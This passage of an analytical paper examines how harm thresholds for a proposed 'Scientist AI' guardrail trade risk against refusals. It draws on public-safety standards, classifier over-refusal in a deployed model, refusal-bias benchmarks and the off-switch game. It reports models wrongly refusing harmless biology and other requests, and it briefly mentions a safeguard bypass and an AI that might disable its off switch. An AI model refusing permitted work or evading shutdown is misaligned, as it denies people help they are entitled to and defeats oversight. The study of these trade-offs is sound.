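How cautious the guardrail that used the worst plausible list was depended on which lists it included. When it included even implausible lists, it was about as cautious as the guardrail that used a single cautious list. When it included only the most plausible lists, it rejected few arms and players often died. This riskier play increased rewards up to a point, but at C = 0.1 early deaths became so common that rewards began to fall, and even a player who cared only about rewards would have wanted more caution. At such lenient settings, the guardrail also usually underestimated the risk of the most dangerous arms and overestimated the risk of safer ones.

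Over the rest of the range, players could earn more only by dying more often, and the experiment can't show which cutoff is best. To choose one, somebody has to decide how many points of reward a death is worth.

In an earlier version of the paper, Bengio and colleagues set the explosion limit at the average reward of the best arm, so that arm exploded on half of all turns. Average rewards are whole numbers, and the normal distribution gives a risk of about 16% for an arm whose average reward is one point lower, 2.3% for two points and 0.13% for three. By this estimate, a cutoff of 0.1 allows an arm two points below the best but rejects an arm one point below.

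A designer who weighed a single turn's reward against the risk of death would choose this cutoff only if they counted a death as a loss of between about 7 and 47 points. If the loss were smaller, the extra point from the riskier arm would justify its added risk of about 14 percentage points. If it were larger, the designer would give up another point to reduce the risk by a further 2.1 percentage points. Even at a risk of 2.3% per turn, a player has about a 44% chance of dying within 25 turns, the length of a full game.

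### Thresholds in public safety and in AI

Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most that a worker should face, and 1 in 10,000 as the most for a member of the public. It based the first figure on what workers in dangerous industries ordinarily accepted. The second is stricter because other people impose the risk on the public for the benefit of society. A worker's death is no less bad than a passer-by's, so the tenfold difference reflects who benefits and who agreed to the risk, neither of which is a factor in the release rule.

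The executive regards a risk of about one in a million per year as broadly acceptable. Between that level and the upper limit, employers must keep reducing the risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement, so they must weigh costs and benefits below the limit too. By contrast, the guardrail releases any answer that raises the probability of harm by less than α, however trivial the question.

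The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a relative limit in its 1986 safety goal, which says that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden death that people living nearby already face from other accidents. On the guardrail's scale, this is a rise of about 0.001 in the log-odds. The commission wanted nuclear power to add no significant risk to people's lives. The limit is set relative to the risk from accidents of every kind, so it would barely change if reactors became more dangerous. The abstention baseline uses the probability of H itself, so its limit can loosen as H becomes more likely.

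Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe require each catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. They started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, about a tenth of them caused by faulty systems, which gave one in ten million for all system failures together. They then divided this by a hundred, the approximate number of possible catastrophic failures they assumed an aircraft had. This resembles deriving α from A_safe, but the regulators had accident records, and nobody has comparable records for the Scientist AI. Choosing to match the safety of recent aircraft was also a judgement about what risk passengers should accept.

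Recent AI safety rules mostly specify how bad an outcome has to be and leave the probability vague. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law does not specify how probable a "material" risk is. OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets a much higher severity threshold, defining severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

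Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses thresholds for what a model can do. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic also raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low".

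Such thresholds are based on an account of how an attack might happen, which is sensible when there are no accident records to count. But two people can both call a risk "low" when one means 1% and the other means one in a million. Bengio and colleagues' rule at least requires designers to write down a number, which a critic can use to calculate what trade-off they are treating as acceptable.

### Refusals by deployed models

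Anthropic faced this trade-off in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 for general use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Flagged requests go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. At launch, the classifiers flagged most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic said it had made the safeguards too broad so that it could release the model safely and soon.

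The classifiers detect suspicious requests and outputs, whereas the Scientist AI's guardrail would compare two forecasts of harm. But choosing a classifier's threshold still means deciding how bad a missed attack is relative to a wrongful refusal. Suppose a classifier blocks a request when the probability that it is malicious reaches t, an honest user gains b from an answer, and answering a malicious user causes a loss L. Allowing a request at that probability is worthwhile when (1 − t) × b is larger than t × L. Blocking at t = 0.01 therefore means treating a missed attack as 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and blocking at t = 0.001 means treating it as 999 times as bad.

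Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It defended the choice as a way to make the model's other abilities widely available, and later explained that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. These reasons support a large L, but they do not determine whether L should be 99 or 999 times b.

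When refused requests go to a weaker model, users lose less from each refusal, so more refusals are justified. Suppose an answer from Fable 5 is worth 1 to a user and adds 0.0005 to the probability of H, and L is 1,000. The expected loss is 0.5, so answering is better than not answering. But if Opus 4.8 can give an answer worth 0.9 with no added risk, Fable 5's answer adds only 0.1 in benefit for the same expected loss, so rerouting the request is better.

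| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's early data on Fable 5, June 2026 | Fewer than 5% of sessions rerouted |
| Artificial Analysis, an independent tester | About 8% of tasks rerouted, mostly science questions |
| Vals AI, another independent tester | Nearly 100% refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions |
| Anthropic's update of August 2026 | About 85% fewer biology requests rerouted than before |

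The testers' figures come from *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a report on independent tests of the model. None of the figures measures only wrongful refusals, since some of the blocked requests may have been dangerous. They also differ because they average over different users. If 3% of sessions were about biology and the classifiers rerouted all of them, the overall rate would be 3%, but a biologist could hardly use the model at work.

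Most of these refusals came from the classifiers, not the model. Anthropic reported that the model itself rarely refused harmless requests in tests on usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But training a model to refuse can involve the same trade-off. In tests of cybersecurity-related coding requests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused harmless ones more often.

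The US government soon began to influence the margin as well. On 12 June, three days after the launch, it placed export controls on the models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because the order excluded foreign nationals and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. It then trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

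In Anthropic's own tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. If attackers could easily have used those models instead, Fable 5's answers added almost nothing to the probability of an attack, and even a large L in the cost-ratio formula would not justify blocking them. A defender of the new classifier could reply that the bypass might have led to more dangerous answers later. Further testing could check that claim about d. Either way, the classifier also blocked more harmless requests, which counts against it.

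Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company reduced biology refusals in August. Anthropic consulted experts, rewrote the rules its classifier learns from and retrained the classifier to allow more questions about health and education. Part of the improvement therefore came from telling harmless and dangerous requests apart more accurately, which reduces wrongful refusals without accepting more risk. But the classifier still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

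Fable 5.1, released in September, was better at cyberattacks than Fable 5, so Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for it. The release also had better classifiers, and Anthropic reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, another Claude model.

### Whether a very low threshold is neutral

Designers still choose an exchange rate when they set α so low that nobody could call it reckless, because a lower α implies a higher L. At a background risk of one in a million, an α of 0.001 allows an added probability of about one in a billion, which makes H a billion times as bad as a lost answer. As α approaches zero, L grows without limit. In the pesticide example, a very low threshold always leads to the decision favored by the designer who puts L at 100,000.

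A low threshold also favours people who lose little when the system refuses to answer. Suppose a city hospital and a nurse on a remote island both ask about an antidote. The hospital has a toxicologist on call, so the answer is worth only 0.01 to it. The nurse has nobody else to ask, so the answer is worth 20. If the guardrail refuses both, it treats them equally, but the nurse's patient loses 2,000 times as much. The refusal also protects people whom a poisoner might have killed with the same information, so a low threshold favours those potential victims over the patient on the island.

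The Fable 5 launch distributed the burdens in a similar way. Anthropic said that blocking almost all biology requests had allowed it to release the model to users in other fields, and that holding the model back would have delayed access by weeks or months. Programmers got most of the benefit of the early release, while the blocking that made it possible mostly harmed biologists. Patients who might need the biologists' drugs could also lose out, without ever having used the model. Anthropic may still have made the right choice, since a delay would not have given the biologists better answers either.

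A low threshold is sometimes neutral between people who disagree about L. If their estimates range from a million to a billion, an answer that adds 0.001 to the probability of H has an expected loss of at least 1,000. Everyone who values the answer at less than 1,000 would withhold it, so the designers don't need to decide whose estimate is right. Many questions about weapons that could kill large numbers of people are like this. But if an answer is worth 1 and adds one in a hundred million to the probability of H, its expected loss ranges from 0.01 to 10, so whether to withhold it depends on whose estimate of L one uses.

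Lowering the system threshold has another drawback. Bengio and colleagues note that a lower A_safe usually makes more Predictors count as dangerous, which may raise R, the share of dangerous Predictors in their safety theorem. The designers would then be promising less residual risk, but with a weaker guarantee that training had produced a Predictor that met the lower threshold. Bengio and colleagues say their framework describes this trade-off and is not meant to resolve it.

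Formal models of cautious learning can make silence look less harmful than it is. *Learning When Not to Learn*, for example, assumes that a learner at each step either abstains, which always earns 0, or acts, which brings a limited gain or an arbitrarily large loss. This fits a trader who can stay out of the market, but not the nurse on the island.

A better argument for low thresholds is that people can often get a withheld answer later but cannot undo a death. The student with the homework question loses little by waiting a week, but the farmer may lose the harvest in that time, and the patient who needs the antidote may die overnight.

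## Whose harms count and who may ask

The loss L in a cost-benefit threshold must be a loss to someone. Designers who agree that H is 1,000 times as bad as a lost answer may still disagree about whose losses the wording of H should cover.

### Who is inside H

Suppose the manager of a mine asks whether a cheap clay lining will keep waste out of a river for twenty years. The river crosses a border just below the mine. The Predictor's answer is 0.8, and if the manager saw it, they would probably buy the lining instead of a better one. With α at 0.1 and probabilities invented for illustration, the outcome depends on how the designers worded H.

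| H | Probability if silent | Probability if answered | Rise in log-odds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worker at the mine is poisoned within 20 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | Release |
| A citizen of the mine's country is poisoned within 20 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | Release |
| Anyone in either country is poisoned within 20 years | 0.03 | 0.08 | 1.03 | Withhold |
| Anyone in either country is poisoned within 200 years | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.79 | Withhold |
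| The river's fish die out within 20 years | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.56 | Withhold |

The lining is equally likely to leak in every row. A designer who wrote "citizen" out of habit, perhaps because a national safety law uses the word, would have left out everyone downstream. Deadlines also exclude people. If the waste took a century to reach the water, only the 200-year version would show any danger, and 200-year forecasts rely more on the Predictor's prior than on its data.

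If harm is defined as a yes-or-no event, H, it can't give some victims partial weight. Many people think the death of a fish matters, but less than the death of a person. If H is "a person is poisoned or the fish die out", both outcomes count the same, and if H mentions only people, the fish count for nothing. Designers could run a separate check for each group, with its own event and threshold. They would then have to state openly how much less they count a fish than a person, or a foreigner than a citizen.

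The same problem arises with the number of victims. Let H be "at least one person dies", and suppose two answers each raise its probability from 0.001 to 0.0012. One is about a ladder that might kill its owner, and the other about a virus that might kill a million people. The expected number of extra deaths is 0.0002 for the ladder and 200 for the virus, but the log-odds rise by 0.18 in both cases, so the guardrail withholds both answers or neither. Changing H to "more than 1,000 people die" would let the guardrail withhold only the virus answer, but it would then release an answer that was certain to kill 900 people.

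In Bengio and colleagues' mental-health example, H is severe harm to N users. If N were 100, H would stay false when a chatbot severely harmed 99 people. A large N strengthens their argument that dangerous Predictors are rare, because more errors have to combine before H occurs. Designers therefore have a technical reason to leave harms to small numbers of people out of H, whatever they think of the victims.

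### An air-defence question

Bombers are attacking a country. One of its officers asks the Predictor whether moving an interceptor battery to a hill north of the capital would stop most of tonight's raid. The Predictor's answer is 0.7, and an officer who saw it would move the battery.

| H | Probability if silent | Probability if answered | Rise in log-odds | Outcome at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
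| More than 50 civilians die in the capital tonight | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 | Release |
| More than 50 people die tonight, soldiers included | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 | Release |
| A member of a bomber crew dies tonight | 0.10 | 0.60 | 2.60 | Withhold |
| Anybody dies tonight | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.42 | Withhold |

Defining harm as "anybody dies tonight" blocks an answer that would probably save dozens of people, even though the definition seems the most impartial because it covers friend and enemy alike. The answer is blocked because somebody will almost certainly die either way, and shooting down a bomber makes a death slightly more likely. The officer's question, like the clinic's question about a dose, falls outside the rule's intended scope because the bombers will arrive whether or not the system answers.

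Designers might borrow a definition from international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and binds both sides regardless of who started the war. If H is "an attack unlawfully kills civilians", the officer gets an answer, and a bomber's navigator is refused the best route to a block of flats but may be given one to a barracks. This definition is neutral between the invader and the invaded, and people in the invaded country could reasonably object to that. Designers who wanted to help only the defender would have to build into H a judgement about who started the war.

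Language models can refuse questions about some wars more often than questions about others. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945, with country names removed. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 8.1%, while three large open models refused between 2.9% and 5.1%. The three closed models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any of the 13 set in the post-Soviet region, which Li and colleagues describe as just as violent. They attribute this difference to filters for sensitive current politics, which they infer from the refusal pattern itself. The comparison also rests on few cases, since Claude's 8.1% is only 11 refusals.

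Models that refused more often did not follow the laws of war more closely in their recommendations. Claude refused least among the closed models and had the highest rate of lawful recommendations, at 92%.

Refusals are rarer when the question is about the law itself. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which tests models on military law, reports refusal rates of 1.7% for Qwen 3 Next 80B and 1.1% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The refusals tended to be on questions with serious consequences, such as when troops may open fire and how they must treat detainees, which are the questions an officer would most need answered.

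### A question about assisted dying

In the air-defence case, the person asking is not one of the people at risk. In another case, a terminally ill woman asks whether a clinic abroad would accept her for an assisted death. The Predictor's answer is 0.9, and she is more likely to go if she sees it.

If H is "the person who asked dies within three months", the answer might raise its probability from 0.50 to 0.65. The log-odds would rise by 0.62, and a guardrail with α at 0.1 would refuse to answer her. If H is "the person who asked dies against her wishes", the answer might make no difference, and if H is "she spends her last month in severe pain", the answer might make it less likely. Someone who thinks ending a life is always a harm would choose the first wording, and someone who cares most about autonomy would choose the second. The Predictor can forecast her death, her wishes and her pain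 without favouring any of these views, but the designers have to pick one.

They could leave the asker out of H and count only harm to others. John Stuart Mill held that preventing harm to others is the only good reason to coerce a competent adult, and on that view the woman should get her answer. But the guardrail would also answer a healthy teenager in a crisis who typed the same question, even though Mill did not apply his principle to children. It could tell the two apart only if it had information about who was asking.

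Harm to third parties also matters here, because some opponents of assisted dying fear that its wider use pressures other ill or disabled people to choose it. One answer to one woman hardly changes that pressure, so it would pass any per-answer check. A policy of answering everyone might change it, and only the system threshold, A_safe, could detect that effect.

If designers tried to stay out of the argument by defining H as "somebody breaks the law", the woman's answer would depend on where she lived, and the guardrail would enforce bad laws as readily as good ones. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested whether language models help users get round rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. In cases that involved no dangerous knowledge, the models helped 40.4% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the control rules. They evidently took some account of whether a rule deserved obedience, but they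 still did not help in most cases where it didn't.

### How far people disagree about harm

Designers who don't want to settle such cases alone could find out what most people consider harmful. In 2023, Aroyo and colleagues released DICES, a dataset in which people in the United States and India rated the safety of chatbot conversations. They collected dozens of ratings for each conversation so that an average would not hide minority opinions. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues released PRISM, for which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models. They found that which models did best depended on whose ratings they counted.

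In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) tried to explain the disagreement. They asked 100 people to rate the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful), and deliberately chose many borderline requests. On average, more educated people, men and liberals gave lower ratings, while people who often used social media or had experienced more abuse online gave higher ones.

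These traits, together with a few psychological ones, explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis allowed traits to combine, while the content of the requests explained about 27%. The figures for traits are low partly because the requests ranged from innocent to appalling, so most of the variation was between requests. Even so, a panel that matched the population in education, sex and politics might miss much of the disagreement, because people who share all three also disagree.

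Requests that involved harm to children, self-harm or crime also scored higher than those that involved psychological or social harm. If designers built H from the average rating, the definition would therefore lean towards physical injury and give less protection to people who suffer mainly from humiliation or exclusion.

In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, people rated each image for harm to themselves and for harm to others. Women were more likely than men to give the higher score, with a probability of 0.55 for harm to themselves and 0.52 for harm to others, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For Black raters compared with White raters, the probabilities were 0.57 and 0.53, and differences between age groups were weak. So these groups came closer to agreeing about harm to others than about harm to themselves. A designer who left the asker out of H and counted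 only harm to third parties would face slightly less disagreement, but would ignore the harms on which groups differ most.

The traits that predict what people want from AI can also differ by country. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) surveyed people in Germany and the United States about AI moderation. Experience with AI made a large difference to support for moderation among Germans, but much less among Americans. Political ideology predicted whether Americans wanted AI to portray society as it ought to be, but the survey found no such link in Germany. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that gender, education and cultural region predicted people's wishes more consistently than age did. People with postgraduate degrees were more likely to want truthfulness and prudence from an AI, and less likely to want politeness. If they write the thresholds,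 their preference for prudence may affect how often the AI refuses everyone else's requests.

Designers can learn from surveys like these how many people would object to a given H, but not whether a foreigner downstream should count, particularly if nobody asked the foreigner. A public procedure would have to settle that question first.

### Limits on access and on questions

Even a definition of harm that everyone accepted would not settle who may use the system. Fornasiere and colleagues want to restrict access, but they are optimistic about a public interface with just two limits. Users could ask questions only in "fact mode", the phrasing that the training data reserves for known information, and they could not ask how agents would behave. For example, they could not ask what an expert chemist in their position would do to make LSD. Another copy of the Scientist AI would filter out such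 questions, along with any others likely to cause significant harm.

Restricting access treats people with accounts and people without them unequally, even if the system then treats all account holders alike. Fact mode applies the same rule to every public user, and most of them lose little, but a historian who wants to know what a medieval doctor would have said about a fever loses more than a doctor who wants to know what causes one.

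The ban on questions about agents also applies to every public user, but its burdens are much less equal. An engineer can still ask whether a bridge will hold, but a woman who has left a violent husband cannot ask whether he is likely to come after her. If a government had fuller access, it could ask how demonstrators would react to a curfew, while the demonstrators could not ask how the police would react to a march. The rule would then widen the gap between the public and the state.

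To apply the guardrail, the Predictor would have to forecast what people will do with an answer, and public users could not see those forecasts. The two limits also would not stop the question about the toxin recipe, because it is a factual question about chemistry and mentions no agent. The harm filter would have to stop it, which brings back the problems of choosing H and not knowing who is asking.

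*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking users' credentials before giving them risky information. A classifier would check whether an output fell into a risky category, such as certain facts about viral surface proteins. The system would then check whether the user had a matching credential, such as a biosafety certification. Users without one could go through verification, and the system's response could range from closer logging to a full refusal. Two people with the same credential would get the same answer. But some honest people would get less than equally honest people elsewhere because they were students or because no body in their country issued the credential.

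### Ten thousand people with one question

Suppose 10,000 people ask the same question about a virus, and exactly one of them is malicious. An answer raises that person's chance of causing an outbreak by 5 percentage points and has no effect on what the others do. Nobody can tell which asker it is. The average added risk per answer is 0.05/10,000, or 5 in a million, while the added risk from answering everyone is 5%. (These are absolute probabilities, which make the sums easier than log-odds.)

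If 10,000 people ask the same question and each answer adds 1 in 200,000 to the risk of harm, a guardrail that withholds only answers adding at least 1 in 10,000 will let the system answer everyone. If the designers also cap the total added risk at 1%, the system can answer only 2,000 people. It must refuse the other 8,000, although answering any one of them would add no more risk than each earlier answer did.

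Besides a running total, Bengio and colleagues mention a fixed limit for each release and a fresh budget for each episode. The three methods produce very different results in this example.

| Policy | People answered | Added risk of an outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 1 in 10,000 per answer, no total | 10,000 | 5% |
| Total of 1%, first come, first served | 2,000 | 1% |
| Total of 1%, split equally between 10,000 askers in advance | 0 | 0 |
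| Total of 1% per day, with 2,000 askers a day for five days | 10,000 | 5% |
| Identity check that stops 90% of malicious askers and 5% of honest ones | About 9,500 | 0.5% |

Splitting the budget equally gives each person a risk allowance of 1 in a million, so nobody can get an answer that carries a risk of 5 in a million. A daily budget avoids this problem but adds up to five times the intended risk by the end of the week.

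First come, first served favours people who hear about the system early, have fast connections or live in a convenient time zone. A lottery would give every asker a 20% chance, including the malicious one, so the expected risk would again be 20% of 5%, or 1%. It would treat people equally before the draw but would sometimes give an answer to a curious teenager and refuse a vaccine laboratory. Serving the most urgent needs first would do more good, but someone would have to rank the needs and check people's claims about them. The Predictor could help forecast the benefit of each answer, but someone would still have to decide whether a rare disease should come before a common one.

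The identity check has the best numbers, since it answers far more people than the lottery at half the risk. But it gives different responses to people who asked the same question, and it may wrongly refuse some groups more often than others. If 8,000 of the askers belong to institutions that issue certificates and 2,000 do not, the 500 wrongful refusals could include 80 people from the first group and 420 from the second. An honest person's chance of being refused would then be 1% in the first group and 21% in the second.

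The number of people the system can serve also depends on the background risk, because the system's actual threshold is in log-odds. With A_safe at 1, the budget would run out after about 340 answers if the background risk were 0.1%, but would cover all 10,000 if it were 10%.

All of this assumes that each answer counts as a separate release, but the formal rule can be read another way. Bengio and colleagues measure an answer's effect by setting the system's output for a single query, which consists of a statement and its context, and leaving the rule for all other queries unchanged. If 10,000 anonymous people type the same words with no further context, they all send the same query. Read literally, the definition would then measure the effect of answering all of them, which is 5 percentage points, and the guardrail would refuse everyone. Adding a user name or a time to the context would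 turn one query into 10,000, and every answer would pass the per-answer limit. An engineer deciding what to store in the context might not realise that this choice determines who gets an answer.

People also share the answers they get. If the first person to receive the figure is sure to post it online, the malicious asker can read it there, so the first release accounts for almost all of the 5 percentage points and later ones add almost nothing. If the Predictor foresaw the posting, the guardrail would refuse the first person. If the guardrail made an exception for that person, it would have little reason to refuse anyone else.

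### Whom current models refuse

No trained Scientist AI exists, so nobody can measure whom it would refuse. Current language models learn refusal differently, but they show that a system can apply one policy to everyone and still serve people unequally.

Part of the inequality depends on which company's model a person uses. *RefusalBench* (2026) put biology questions to 19 models, including harmless ones about established proteins and published protocols. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the harmless questions, Claude Opus 4.7 76.6% and GPT-5.5 57.9%, while Grok 4.20 refused 3.0%. The study found no significant difference between American and Asian developers, but with so few models it could easily have missed a real difference.

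Other studies kept the question the same and changed the asker. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave 2,219 prompts about gender, race, religion and politics to two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. Some versions began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", and others instead gave the instruction in African American or Singaporean English. Saying that the user was Black increased refusals, while writing in dialect reduced them almost to zero. They wrote the dialect themselves with an AI's help, so real speakers might get different results. They also describe an earlier study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 withheld information more often from users who seemed less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the United States.

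Whether a model refuses can also depend on whom the request targets. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) adapted 800 requests for abusive text from an existing dataset to target each of 41 groups. Across GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, refusals were most common when the target was Mexican, transgender, Jewish or Muslim, and least common when the target was American, Canadian, French or Taoist. GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender. Refusing these requests protects the target, so Americans got less protection from abuse than Mexicans did.

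When the request is harmless or helpful, the same kind of gap hurts the group that the model refuses more. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental-health conditions, in situations such as renting a room or getting help with housing. Gemma 3 and Mistral never refused. Llama 3.1 refused to say how it would feel about the person 43 of 60 times for North Koreans and 20 of 60 times for Americans. On questions about what action to take, it refused 58 of 60 times for North Koreans and 33 of 60 times for Americans. To judge a refusal rate, an auditor therefore has to know whether the group would have gained or lost from an answer.

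A guardrail based on accurate forecasts would avoid refusals that come from crude associations between words and danger, but it can still treat people unequally. In the earlier virus example, a malicious person who gets an answer becomes 5 percentage points more likely to cause an outbreak. If the context reveals each asker's country, and 1 in 100,000 askers from one country is malicious but 1 in 100 from another, the average added risk per answer is 5 in 10 million for the first country and 5 in 10,000 for the second. A guardrail with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would answer the first group and refuse the second, even though 99% of the second group are honest. The forecast would be unprejudiced and correct on average, but whether honest people should be refused because of their compatriots' record is a moral question that forecasting can't settle.

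Designers could remove nationality from the context, but the Predictor might infer it from a user's language or earlier questions. If they removed those as well, the Predictor would assign everyone the same average risk. It might then refuse some people it used to answer, and answer some dangerous people it used to refuse.

Checking for such gaps requires counting refusals. Kashif and colleagues found that bias audits often discard refusals before scoring. When the researchers put the refusals back, none of the seven scoring methods they tried identified the disparity, because each method scored one response at a time and a polite refusal looks unbiased by itself. Several methods made the models look less biased against North Koreans, because the extra refusals counted as unbiased answers. The researchers recommend reporting refusal rates separately for each group. For a Scientist AI, that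 would mean recording how often each group received "noprediction". If the groups are made up of askers, the operators would need to know who was asking, and a system that treated everyone alike by ignoring identity would not have collected that information.

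## Assistance games and whether the guardrail only moves the problem

The designers of a Scientist AI write down H and the thresholds before anyone asks a question. In an assistance game, the AI instead learns people's values as it works. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, bases this approach on three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

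Both designs respond to the value specification problem, the difficulty of describing what people value accurately enough for an AI to act well on the description. Assistance games address this problem explicitly. A critic could say that the guardrail has the same problem, because "harm" must be specified just as "value" must.

### A game with a hidden payoff

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues formally defined the assistance game. A human and an AI act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. In one of their examples, an AI helps a person make office supplies.

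| Element | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| States, S | The situations the world can be in | How many paperclips and staples the person owns |
| Actions | What each player can do | The person makes two items, and the AI makes 50 of each kind or 90 of one |
| Transition rule, T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | New items join the stock |
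| Reward parameter, θ | What the person wants, which only the person knows | The value of a paperclip, from 0 to 1, where a staple is worth 1 − θ |
| Reward, R | The payoff to both players | θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples |
| Starting distribution, P₀ | The probability of each starting state and each θ, which both players know | Every θ is equally likely |

The full definition also has a discount factor, which can make later rewards count for less. In the example, the person acts first and the AI watches.

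Russell's slides on the Future of Life Institute website (2019) set θ to 0.49, so the person likes staples slightly more than paperclips. A person who ignored the AI would make two staples, worth 1.02. The AI would infer a preference for staples and make 90 more, for a total of 46.92. If the person instead makes one staple and one paperclip, worth 1.00, an AI that understands the hint makes 50 of each, for a total of 51.00. The person gives up 0.02 at first, but the final total is about 4 higher. Nobody has to program the teaching or the learning, because both players gain from them.

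Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the two players can play optimally using only the current state and the AI's belief about θ, which is the probability it gives to each possible value. The AI doesn't need to remember how it arrived at that belief. It also doesn't adopt the person's tastes. If somebody wants coffee in the morning, the AI should fetch them coffee, not want coffee itself.

An AI of this kind is not disinterested in LawZero's sense, because by design it prefers whatever outcome its user prefers.

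### Asking before acting

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to work out when an AI would let a person switch it off. The AI can act at once, drop the action, or announce it and wait for the person to allow or stop it.

For example, an AI that tidies a computer might consider deleting an old archive. With probability 0.6 the archive is clutter, and deleting it is worth +10 to the owner. With probability 0.4 it holds the only copies of family letters, and deleting it is worth −20. The owner knows which it is.

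| What the AI does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Deletes the archive | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Drops the idea | 0 |
| Asks the owner, who decides | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Asking is best because the owner allows the deletion only when it helps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person always decides correctly, asking is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the AI gives some probability to a gain and some to a loss. The AI therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, whatever the sizes of the gain and the loss.

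The result weakens if people make mistakes. If the owner chooses wrongly in a share e of cases, asking is worth 6(1 − e) − 8e, or 6 − 14e. This is 4.6 when e is 10%, and negative when e is above about 43%, in which case the AI should drop the idea without asking. The paper uses a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. It gives a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car as an example of a person who shouldn't get an off switch.

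An AI that is certain of what the person wants will defer only to someone who never makes mistakes, so overconfidence makes an AI hard to correct. Too much uncertainty is also a problem, because the AI can no longer tell which actions are worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the person is the AI's only source of information in their model. An AI with another source might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

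A guardrail could instead decide whether the AI may delete the archive, with H defined as "the owner loses an irreplaceable file". The probability of H is close to zero if the AI deletes nothing and 40% if it deletes the archive, so the guardrail blocks the deletion. The owner gets 0, which is better than −2 but worse than 6. H doesn't depend on the size of the loss, so the guardrail would still block the deletion if the letters were worth only 10, even though deleting the archive would then be worth +2 on average.

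The guardrail can also reach 6 if it refers the case to the owner. Bengio and colleagues allow for this in their 2025 proposal, where they write that the system can "escalate a query or defer to humans". In the 2026 paper, the "noprediction" symbol can trigger a safe fallback, which could be referring the case to a person.

An assistance AI decides whether to ask the owner, while a guardrail follows a written instruction. If the archive is 99% likely to be clutter, deleting it has an expected value of 9.7. Asking first has an expected value of 9.9, minus the burden of interrupting the owner. If that burden is 1, asking is worth only 8.9, so an assistance AI deletes the archive. Under a guardrail that takes the baseline risk to be one in a million, the 1% risk raises the log-odds of harm by 9.2. The guardrail would therefore refer this case, along with almost every other deletion.

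It also matters whom the system asks. The owner of the archive is the right person to ask because nobody else stands to lose. When a user asks about a toxin, the user may intend to poison someone, so the system has to ask somebody else, and the designers have to choose that person.

### Reading preferences from behaviour

To learn from watching a person, an assistance AI needs a list of possible preferences, a starting probability for each, and a model of how people with those preferences behave. Designers usually supply all three.

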